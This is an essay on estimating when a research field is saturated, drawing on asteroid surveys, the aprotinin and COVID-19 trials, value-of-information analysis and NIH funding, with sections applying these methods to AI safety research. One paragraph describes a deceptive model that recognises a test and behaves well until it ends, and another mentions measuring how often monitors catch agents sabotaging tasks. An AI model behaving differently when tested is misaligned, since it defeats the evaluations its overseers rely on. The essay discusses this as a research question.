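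A simple model explains the warning about effort. If each year of observing finds the same fraction of the asteroids that remain, going from 50% to 90% takes 2.3 times as long as finding the first 50%. A survey that detects 175 large asteroids will find about 140 new ones when the catalogue is 20% complete but only about nine when it is 95% complete, so each discovery takes 16 times as much observing. In this model, the marginal value of searching halves after every fixed amount of observing, so towards the end it falls much faster than on a logarithmic curve, where it halves only when cumulative effort doubles.

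### Errors in the estimate

The rediscovery method works well only if known and unknown asteroids are equally easy to detect, and they usually aren't. Suppose there are 800 easy asteroids and 200 hard ones, and astronomers have found 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Their catalogue contains 760 of the 1,000 asteroids, so it is 76% complete. A new survey then detects half of the easy asteroids and 5% of the hard ones. Of its 410 detections, 362 are already in the catalogue, which suggests that the catalogue is 88% complete and that only about 100 asteroids remain to be found, when the true number is 240.

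Morrison and colleagues reported this problem in 2001, when the rediscovery method gave a total of slightly more than 800. They treated that figure as a lower bound because the method undercounts asteroids that are hard to see, and they thought the true total was probably as high as 1,000. The bias can be very large for small asteroids. Harris found that surveys detect 10-metre asteroids nearly 1,000 times more efficiently when they approach Earth very slowly.

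Astronomers correct for this by simulating which orbits each survey can detect. The corrections seem reliable for large asteroids. In 2021, *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated* compared the results of four surveys and found no significant differences. Replacing the assumed set of orbits with a newer one hardly changed the estimate, which was 940 large asteroids, give or take 10.

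Even so, a small mistake in the total can cause a large mistake in the remainder. In 2017 astronomers discovered that a database had been rounding the brightness of asteroids in a way that slightly inflated their estimates. Fixing this reduced the estimated number of large asteroids by 7%, from 990 to 921. But 884 were already in the catalogue, so the estimated number left to find fell by almost two-thirds, from 106 to 37. The second change would have mattered more to anyone deciding whether to pay for more searching.

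### The search for smaller asteroids

Congress set a harder goal before the first search was finished. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) shows that the agency missed the deadline by a long way.

| Width | Goal | Found by August 2025 | Estimated number left | Share found |
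|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km | 90% by 2008 | 874 | 50 | 95% |
| Over 140 m | 90% by 2020 | 11,373 | 14,000 | 45% |

The number of large asteroids found is lower than in 2011, probably because astronomers infer most sizes from brightness and have revised many of them. Estimates of the share of smaller asteroids found also vary a little. NASA's planetary defence officer put it at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026) puts it at only about 10% for objects between 45 and 140 metres wide.

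Progress towards the 140-metre goal has been slow. The share of these asteroids found rose from 24% in September 2014 to 45% in April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that rate, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90% in about 2047.

Better telescopes should help complete the catalogue sooner. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, by June 2028. It will detect dark asteroids, which reflect little visible light, and some of those that approach from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes can see very little. Grav (2023), in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model*, expects the catalogue to be about 76% complete after the telescope's first five years. The Rubin Observatory in Chile has begun a separate ten-year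 survey, which should detect about 73% of the asteroids over 140 metres whose orbits pass closest to Earth's, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025).

Yearly discoveries would be a poor substitute for these estimates, because a drop in discoveries does not show that few asteroids are left to find. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reported that discoveries of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes were running a few hundred behind the previous year. Existing telescopes may have found many of the easiest ones, but thousands of dangerous asteroids are still undiscovered.

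Headcounts and budgets would mislead in the opposite direction. In May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant in charge and a $41 million budget for its programme to find and track asteroids. By those measures planetary defence is very neglected, but another ground-based survey for asteroids over 1 km would find almost nothing new.

### The aprotinin trials

Surgeons used the drug aprotinin to reduce bleeding during heart operations, so that patients would need less donated blood. Between 1987 and 2002, researchers published 64 controlled trials that tested whether it worked. Most were small, with a median of 64 patients.

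Fergusson and colleagues (2005) asked how many of these trials had been necessary. An ordinary meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A cumulative meta-analysis adds the trials one at a time in order of publication and recalculates the combined result after each. This shows when the estimate stopped changing and when chance was no longer a plausible explanation for it.

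For aprotinin, that point came with the 12th trial, in June 1992. The combined odds ratio had settled at 0.25, meaning the drug cut the odds of needing a transfusion by three-quarters. If 60% of patients needed a transfusion without aprotinin, about 27% would need one with it. Even the most cautious reading of the combined results, an odds ratio of 0.65, would lower that 60% to 49%.

Researchers went on to publish 52 more trials, which made the estimate more precise, but not by much. If all 64 had been the same size and had agreed with one another, the range of uncertainty after the last would have been 43% as wide as after the 12th. Meanwhile, patients in the comparison groups went without a drug known to reduce transfusions. In a trial with 32 patients in each group, about ten more people in the comparison group would have needed donated blood, assuming the same 60% rate.

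Some of the later trials must have been under way before June 1992, when their organisers could not have known the result, but that can't explain trials published ten years later. More likely, researchers weren't reading one another's work. The typical report cited only 20% of the earlier trials. According to Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin*, the share fell from a high of 33% to 10% in the most recent reports, and none of the reports cited the systematic reviews published in 1994 and 1997.

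Only seven of 44 later reports cited the largest study, which had 1,784 patients. Omitting it may have done less harm than it seems, because its senior author later said it did not meet modern standards for a randomised trial. That was still a reason to discuss the study rather than leave it out.

Reading earlier research more carefully may not be enough to prevent redundant trials. Researchers also ran apparently redundant trials of tranexamic acid, another drug that reduces bleeding, and many of them cited a systematic review that had already treated the question as answered. A new trial can earn researchers a publication or a doctorate even if it adds nothing to what doctors know.

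### A question the trials couldn't answer

BART, a large Canadian trial, stopped early in 2007 because more patients were dying with aprotinin than with two older drugs, tranexamic acid and aminocaproic acid. Roughly 6% of patients given aprotinin died, compared with about 4% of those given the other drugs. This was a relative increase of about 50%, though the margin of error included an increase as small as 6%. The manufacturer withdrew aprotinin from the market.

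The earlier trials were far too small to detect a rise in the death rate from 4% to 6%. With 32 patients in each group, that rise would mean about two deaths instead of one. A trial would need around 1,900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 2007 review pooled deaths from about 50 trials, but only seven of those trials had set out to study mortality, and few described how they had followed patients after surgery.

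Pooling the trials didn't reveal the danger either. An updated analysis of 49 trials with 7,439 patients found no increase in deaths compared with a placebo or no treatment. This doesn't necessarily contradict BART, which compared aprotinin with other drugs that reduce bleeding. Surgeons had to choose among these drugs, but most of the trials had compared aprotinin with a placebo or no treatment. More trials of that kind wouldn't have shown which drug to choose, however many patients they enrolled.

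The safety question was also harder to settle than the transfusion question. Three observational studies, the largest with more than 78,000 patients, had linked aprotinin to higher mortality, but surgeons tended to give it to patients who were already at greater risk. European regulators later found problems with how BART had been run, and in 2012 they recommended allowing aprotinin again for some heart operations.

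Research on aprotinin was therefore saturated on one question and neglected on another for about 15 years. Counting trials, patients or papers would have made the whole subject look crowded. Fergusson's later work is a better response to saturation. After helping to show that the transfusion question was settled, he led BART, which compared the drugs surgeons were choosing between.

### Value of information

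Value-of-information analysis is economists' formal method for deciding whether another study is worth its cost. It treats research as valuable only if it could change a decision, and calculates that value by multiplying the chance of a change by how much better the new decision would be.

Suppose a health service is deciding whether to give a new drug to 100,000 patients. It thinks there is a 90% chance that the drug works, with a benefit worth $100 per patient, and a 10% chance that it does harm worth $200 per patient. The drug's expected value is $70 per patient, so without more evidence the service should use it. A perfect study would let the service avoid the drug if it is harmful, which is worth $20 per patient on average, or $2 million in total.

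No study of this drug can be worth more than $2 million to the health service, and a real study is worth less because its answer might be wrong. If earlier trials had already reduced the chance of harm to 0.1%, even a perfect study would be worth only $20,000, so it would not be worth paying much to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

By June 1992, another small trial of aprotinin had almost no chance of changing anyone's mind about whether the drug reduced the need for transfusions. A trial large enough to measure deaths could have changed which drug surgeons used. Only the large trial was worth funding, though the two would have looked much the same in a count of publications.

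The same reasoning explains why astronomers keep observing an asteroid after finding it. In January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, which required NASA to alert the government. Further observations lowered the estimate to almost zero by the end of February. These observations were valuable even though they showed that no action was necessary, because a different result might have led to an evacuation plan or a mission to deflect the asteroid.

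Finding an asteroid is less useful when nobody can act on the discovery. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times reported that there is still no working defence. Building one would make each future discovery more useful, so the value of searching depends partly on defence work, which a count of asteroids doesn't measure.

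A weakness of the analysis is that someone has to list the possible decisions and estimate the chances. A health service that considered only aprotinin's effect on transfusions in 1992 would have correctly calculated that further research on that effect was worthless, but it would have missed the value of studying the drug's other effects.

### Which parts of AI safety research can be measured

Astronomers and medical researchers could measure completion because they had something definite to count, such as asteroids above a certain width or patients who needed transfusions. Their findings also stayed valid for years, since near-Earth asteroids keep their orbits long enough to make a catalogue useful, and a drug that reduced bleeding in 1992 still did so in 2002. Finally, astronomers agreed that a confirmed orbit would count as an answer, and medical researchers agreed that the result of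 a randomised trial would.

Most lists of open problems in AI safety lack an agreed test, so an estimate of how complete the whole field is would mean little. But some narrower tasks nearly meet all three conditions. The best candidate may be the search for ways to make one particular model misbehave. If the developer stops updating the model, what is being searched stays fixed, and testers can check each failure by trying to reproduce it.

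Two teams could then use the rediscovery method. Suppose one team finds 40 kinds of failure, and a second team, working independently, finds 30, of which 24 are on the first team's list. The first list is probably about 80% complete, so there are about 50 kinds in total. Together the teams have found 46, so around four remain to be found. The teams would have to agree beforehand on what makes two failures the same kind, because broader categories would produce more overlap and make the search look closer to finished.

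The estimate would also be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy failures, just as early surveys undercounted asteroids that were hard to see. Choosing teams with very different methods would help, such as one that writes prompts by hand and one that examines the model's internal activity. Infrared telescopes similarly pick up dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss.

Deliberate deception is much harder to survey. Asteroids don't react to being observed, but a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Both teams could then miss the same dangerous behaviour. Their lists would overlap almost perfectly, and they would estimate that nothing was left to find. Astronomers can simulate which asteroids a telescope will miss because they understand how telescopes and orbits work. Nobody understands models well enough to make the same correction for deception.

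Cumulative meta-analysis could suit questions about particular safety methods, such as how often a monitor catches an agent trying to sabotage its task. Researchers would need to measure the same outcome in the same way, then add each new experiment to the combined result. A method that works on one year's models can fail on the next year's, so analysts could order the experiments by model capability as well as by date. One more experiment would add little if the results stayed the same across several generations of models, but if they got worse with each generation, the question would still be open however many experiments there were.

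Value of information can be used more widely because it doesn't require a count of everything that remains. Before testing a model for dangerous capabilities, a company could write down which results would make it delay the release or add a safeguard. If it would release the model whatever the test found, repeating the test has little value for that decision, even if hardly anyone else works on the subject. Another test may be well worth running if a plausible result would stop the release, even in a field that already has thousands of papers.

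## Fields that grew very fast: medical budgets, COVID-19 and large sciences

Money and people can enter a field faster than anyone can measure what they add. This happened to American medical research around 2000 and to COVID-19 research in 2020, and it happens more slowly in any science that publishes more papers every year. In each case, some of the usual counts were misleading, and a less obvious count could have given an earlier warning.

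### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised NIH's budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for inflation, the increase was 73%, from $22 billion to $38 billion in 2020 dollars, according to *Doubling Down*. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2008) adjusts for the cost of medical research instead and puts the real increase at 66%.

Researchers responded by submitting more proposals. NIH awarded more and larger grants, so the success rate stayed at about 25% throughout the doubling. Laboratories also took on many more graduate students and postdocs (recent PhD graduates who do much of the hands-on work).

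The growth then stopped abruptly when the government nearly froze the budget. By 2007, the budget bought 10.9% less research than at its peak. NIH cut the number of new awards by 20% between 2003 and 2006. That alone would have lowered the success rate of applications from 25% to 20%, but it fell further because researchers who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. In its own laboratories, NIH also cut the number of principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, by 9%.

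The extra money didn't produce an obvious surge in results. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept rising after 1999, but not much faster than before. Biology and medicine got a larger share of the country's basic research budget, yet their share of its scientific articles didn't grow. Papers are a crude measure, and Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge it is hard to know whether a slower increase would have achieved more. Still, their account fits the small effect Jacob and Lefgren found at NIH's funding cut-off.

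The budget was therefore a misleading measure of how much more research the country was getting. The success rate was not a useful early warning either, because applications and awards grew together and the rate fell only after the boom had ended. The number of postdocs would have been a better early sign, because it rose quickly during the doubling, when NIH could still have compared it with the number of independent posts likely to exist five years later.

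### The costs of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the disappointing results partly by adjustment costs, which are the costs of expanding an organisation rather than of running a larger one. These costs include recruiting and training staff, and economists often assume that doubling the speed of expansion more than doubles them. If hiring *n* people in one year costs *n*² units, a laboratory that hires ten people in one year pays 100 units, while one that hires two a year for five years pays 20.

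A slowdown causes a different problem, because the number of job openings depends on how fast a field is growing. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, grows by 20% a year and has to replace another 5% who leave. It has 250 openings a year. If growth stops, it has only 50, even though nobody has cut the budget. This mostly hurts people who trained during the boom.

In medical research, many of those people were postdocs. Young scientists were already waiting longer for independence before the doubling, and the extra money didn't solve that problem. Scientists received their first standard NIH research grant at an average age of 42.9 in 2005, up from 37.3 in the mid-1980s.

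AI safety is growing much faster than NIH did. NIH's budget rose by about 14% a year before adjusting for inflation, while nine of AI safety's philanthropic funders expect to more than triple their giving in 2026. AI safety is also training more people than it has jobs for. If the field has 1,500 people, grows by 40% a year and loses 5% of its staff annually, it has about 675 openings a year. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026. With 3,000 people and the same rates, the field would still have only 1,350 openings a year, or 150 if growth stopped.

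However, a slowdown would probably do less damage in AI safety. A biologist may train for more than a decade to run a laboratory, while most technical fellowships last months and teach skills that other employers want. Funders can also buy computing power, which they can cut without laying anyone off.

Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp rise in spending is sometimes better than a gradual one. A deadline is an obvious reason to spend faster. If powerful AI is five years away, a ten-year expansion would finish too late. Funders can still prepare for budgets to level off. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small payment to each grant, which universities would save and use to support researchers when that happens. Similar reserves would have helped AI safety grantees when FTX collapsed.

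### 720,000 authors in 19 months

Researchers had a much stronger reason to work quickly on COVID-19. By 1 August 2021, the publication database Scopus listed about 210,000 items on the disease by 720,801 authors, according to *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021). These made up 3.7% of everything in Scopus from the start of 2020. COVID-19 research gained 245,222 authors in 2020, while HIV/AIDS research never gained more than 17,968 in a year.

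Many of the new authors were working outside their specialty. Among those with at least five full papers in their careers, 28% published their COVID-19 work mainly in a subfield outside their usual three. For example, an expert on solar cells wrote about the spread of COVID-19 among healthcare staff, and specialists in ornithology and architecture also published on the disease.

The total also overstates the amount of research. Only 54% of the items were ordinary articles, and the rest included letters, editorials and notes. One author had 217 COVID-19 publications, but only nine were full papers.

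Citation counts made the research look even more valuable. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* found that COVID-19 articles received an average of 16 citations, compared with about four for other articles from the same period. Some of the most-cited papers were important early descriptions of hospital patients in Wuhan, but the average was probably also high because so many people were writing about the same disease and needed earlier papers to cite.

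### Thousands of trials, few answers

Researchers started clinical trials just as quickly. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found almost 700 trials within 100 days, with plans to enrol almost 400,000 people. The median drug trial in *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* had a target of 100 participants. That is far too few to measure an effect on deaths, as with the small aprotinin trials. If 2% of patients die without treatment, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drug that halves the death rate.

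Janet Woodcock of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments. She first expected about 6% of trial arms (groups of patients who all get the same treatment) to produce data that doctors could act on, according to the Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. PharmTech (2021) later reported her finding that only 5% of more than 400 trials were "randomized and adequately powered", meaning they assigned treatments at random and had enough patients to detect an effect. Woodcock (2021) also wrote in *Re-evaluating clinical trials to ensure their effective progress* that the FDA had found many small trials testing similar treatments on similar patients.

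Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) were less harsh. In *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, they judged 29.9% of early trials informative. A trial counted as informative if it didn't repeat an earlier one, had a sound design and could recruit patients roughly on schedule. But they did not check whether the planned number of patients was large enough, which was one of the FDA's two main tests.

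Hutchinson and colleagues' test for repetition was also lenient. A trial failed only if it matched an earlier one in almost every detail, and just 4.1% did. When they ignored differences in the comparison group and the main outcome, 81.9% of trials resembled an earlier one. Some repetition is useful because it shows whether a result holds up, but scattered small trials that measure different outcomes are hard to combine.

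### The trials that settled treatment questions

A few large trials produced much of the useful evidence. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) reported that one register listed more than 8,000 randomised trials by February 2022, of which 17% had reported results. Six major platform trials recruited about 135,000 people and received over $100 million in funding.

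A platform trial tests several treatments under one set of rules and can add or drop treatments as results arrive. It can also use the same comparison group for all of them. Five separate trials with 1,000 patients in each group would need 10,000 patients, while a platform trial of the same five treatments with one shared comparison group would need 6,000.

In June 2020, the British platform trial RECOVERY announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced COVID-19 deaths. Across hospitals in 49 countries, steroid use among patients on oxygen rose from 25–30% early in the pandemic to about 70% by May 2021. Glasziou and colleagues estimate that the result probably saved between half a million and two million lives. Yet RECOVERY would have failed Hutchinson and colleagues' design test, which required that neither patients nor doctors know who received the treatment, so even a careful checklist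 can miss the most valuable work.

Large trials also helped end the use of treatments that didn't work. American hospitals gave the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to almost half their COVID-19 patients in March 2020, but to only 3–4% after RECOVERY found no benefit. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2021) reports that Francis Collins, then NIH's director, listed it first among treatments that had failed in large, rigorous trials. By August 2020, researchers had registered more than 250 trials of hydroxychloroquine.

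Vaccines were the other great success. Regulators authorised the first widely used ones in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. Those vaccines and the lives dexamethasone saved easily justify a sudden increase in research, but not the thousands of weak trials, which sometimes competed with better ones for patients.

In mid-2020, doctors still didn't know whether most of the drugs they were using for COVID-19 worked, even though counts of papers, authors or trials would have made treatment research look extremely crowded. Spending could have been just as misleading a measure, because the six platform trials cost very little by the standards of medical research. Trial registries, which list a trial's planned size and design before it has any results, gave the best early warning.

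AI safety has also attracted many people from outside the field, who seem to have written most of its recent conference papers. But small, repetitive AI experiments usually do less harm than small drug trials, because a patient in a weak trial may be unavailable for a better one. Any number of teams can test the same AI model at once, and they compete mainly for computing power, experienced supervisors and readers' attention.

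Questions in AI safety would also be harder to settle with a few large experiments, because the results might not hold for more capable models. Funders could still copy the registries by asking grantees to state in advance which models they will test, how many times they will run each experiment and what result would count as failure. A rising share of near-identical or badly designed plans would signal wasteful crowding long before any papers appeared.

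### New ideas in large fields

A field can also become so large that researchers can't keep up with it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers and measured, among other things, how much each paper disrupted earlier work. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on, and as developing existing ideas if they usually cite both.

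The table shows their estimates for fields of different sizes. The last column is the number of papers multiplied by the share that are highly disruptive, meaning in the top 5% by this measure.

| Papers per year in the field | Disruptive | Highly disruptive | Number of highly disruptive papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

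Although the shares fall sharply, the number of highly disruptive papers still grows. The first tenfold increase in papers adds 272 of them and the second adds 240, so returns are close to logarithmic. The number of all disruptive papers rises much faster, from 490 to 13,000. These figures look more like diminishing returns than an end to new ideas in the field.

New work has a harder time displacing established papers as a field grows. The rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but 0.74 in a field with 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

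Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers who can't keep up may rely on papers that everyone already knows, and authors then have to present their own work in relation to those papers. New ideas may also arrive too fast for any of them to get enough attention to spread. Successful papers typically took about nine years to join the most-cited 0.1% in small fields, but usually a year or less in the largest ones, so a good idea that went unnoticed at first in a large field had little chance of catching up.

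Large fields also tend to be older, and a field's list of important papers might settle with age, whatever the field's size. In their supplementary analysis, Chu and Evans controlled for calendar year and lasting differences between fields. A tenfold rise in papers then increased the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold rise would add 0.18, a little over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Size seems to matter, but other differences between fields may account for most of the pattern.

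Another study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), covered 45 million papers and 3.5 million patents over six decades and found that research had become less disruptive in every field. But a decline over time doesn't prove that crowding was the cause.

Citation measures of disruption can also go wrong when records are incomplete. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, it can't show that later papers also cite the work that paper built on, so the paper looks disruptive. More gaps in older records would therefore exaggerate the decline. The 2021 study also analysed the wording of titles and abstracts, which avoids this problem. *Below the Surface* (2026), which is generally pessimistic about the growth of science, accepts that some fields may be mature and that others, including mathematics and AI, have recently made fundamental advances.

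AI safety may be approaching the size at which these problems become noticeable. If the number of safety preprints published each year keeps growing as fast as it did between 2021 and 2025, it will exceed 10,000 by 2027. Safety researchers also compete for attention with the rest of machine learning.

One possible warning sign is a list of the most-cited safety papers that hardly changes from year to year. But the list could also keep changing just because papers about old models quickly become outdated, so tracking papers about general methods would be more informative. The make-up of research teams might also help, since *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* found that young fields tend to have small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds. AI safety's fellowships would complicate that comparison, because they bring in early-career researchers whatever stage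 the field has reached.

### Falling research productivity

The economics paper *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress in a field with the number of researchers needed to produce it. It treats the growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than 6% as much to the growth rate.

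*Below the Surface* cites the same research for a 41-fold fall in research productivity across the American economy since the 1930s. Bloom and colleagues explain that growth continued because the number of researchers rose enough to make up for the decline. This pattern resembles the logarithmic law.

But a constant percentage gain is a demanding standard, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questioned why it should be the benchmark. Going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 is one doubling, and so is going from 10 billion to 20 billion, but the second adds five million times as many transistors. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each researcher accounts for nearly 280,000 times as many added transistors.

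Neither measure shows whether the research was worth paying for. Suppose a doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers but is worth 100 times as much to the people who use chips. Each researcher would then add more than five times as much value as before. A headcount or a chart of falling productivity would make chip research look saturated even though extra work was still very valuable.

In AI safety, percentages can make progress look better than it is. Suppose each doubling of research effort halves the rate at which AI agents cause serious damage. The first doubling cuts incidents from 1,000 a year to 500, and the second cuts them to 250. Both are 50% reductions, but the second prevents half as many incidents and takes twice as many added researchers, so each added researcher prevents a quarter as many.

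The result changes if people use agents more. If use quadruples between the two improvements, the 500 remaining incidents become 2,000, and the second improvement prevents 1,000 of them. Each extra researcher then prevents as many incidents as in the first round, although the field has grown and the percentage of incidents it prevents is no larger.
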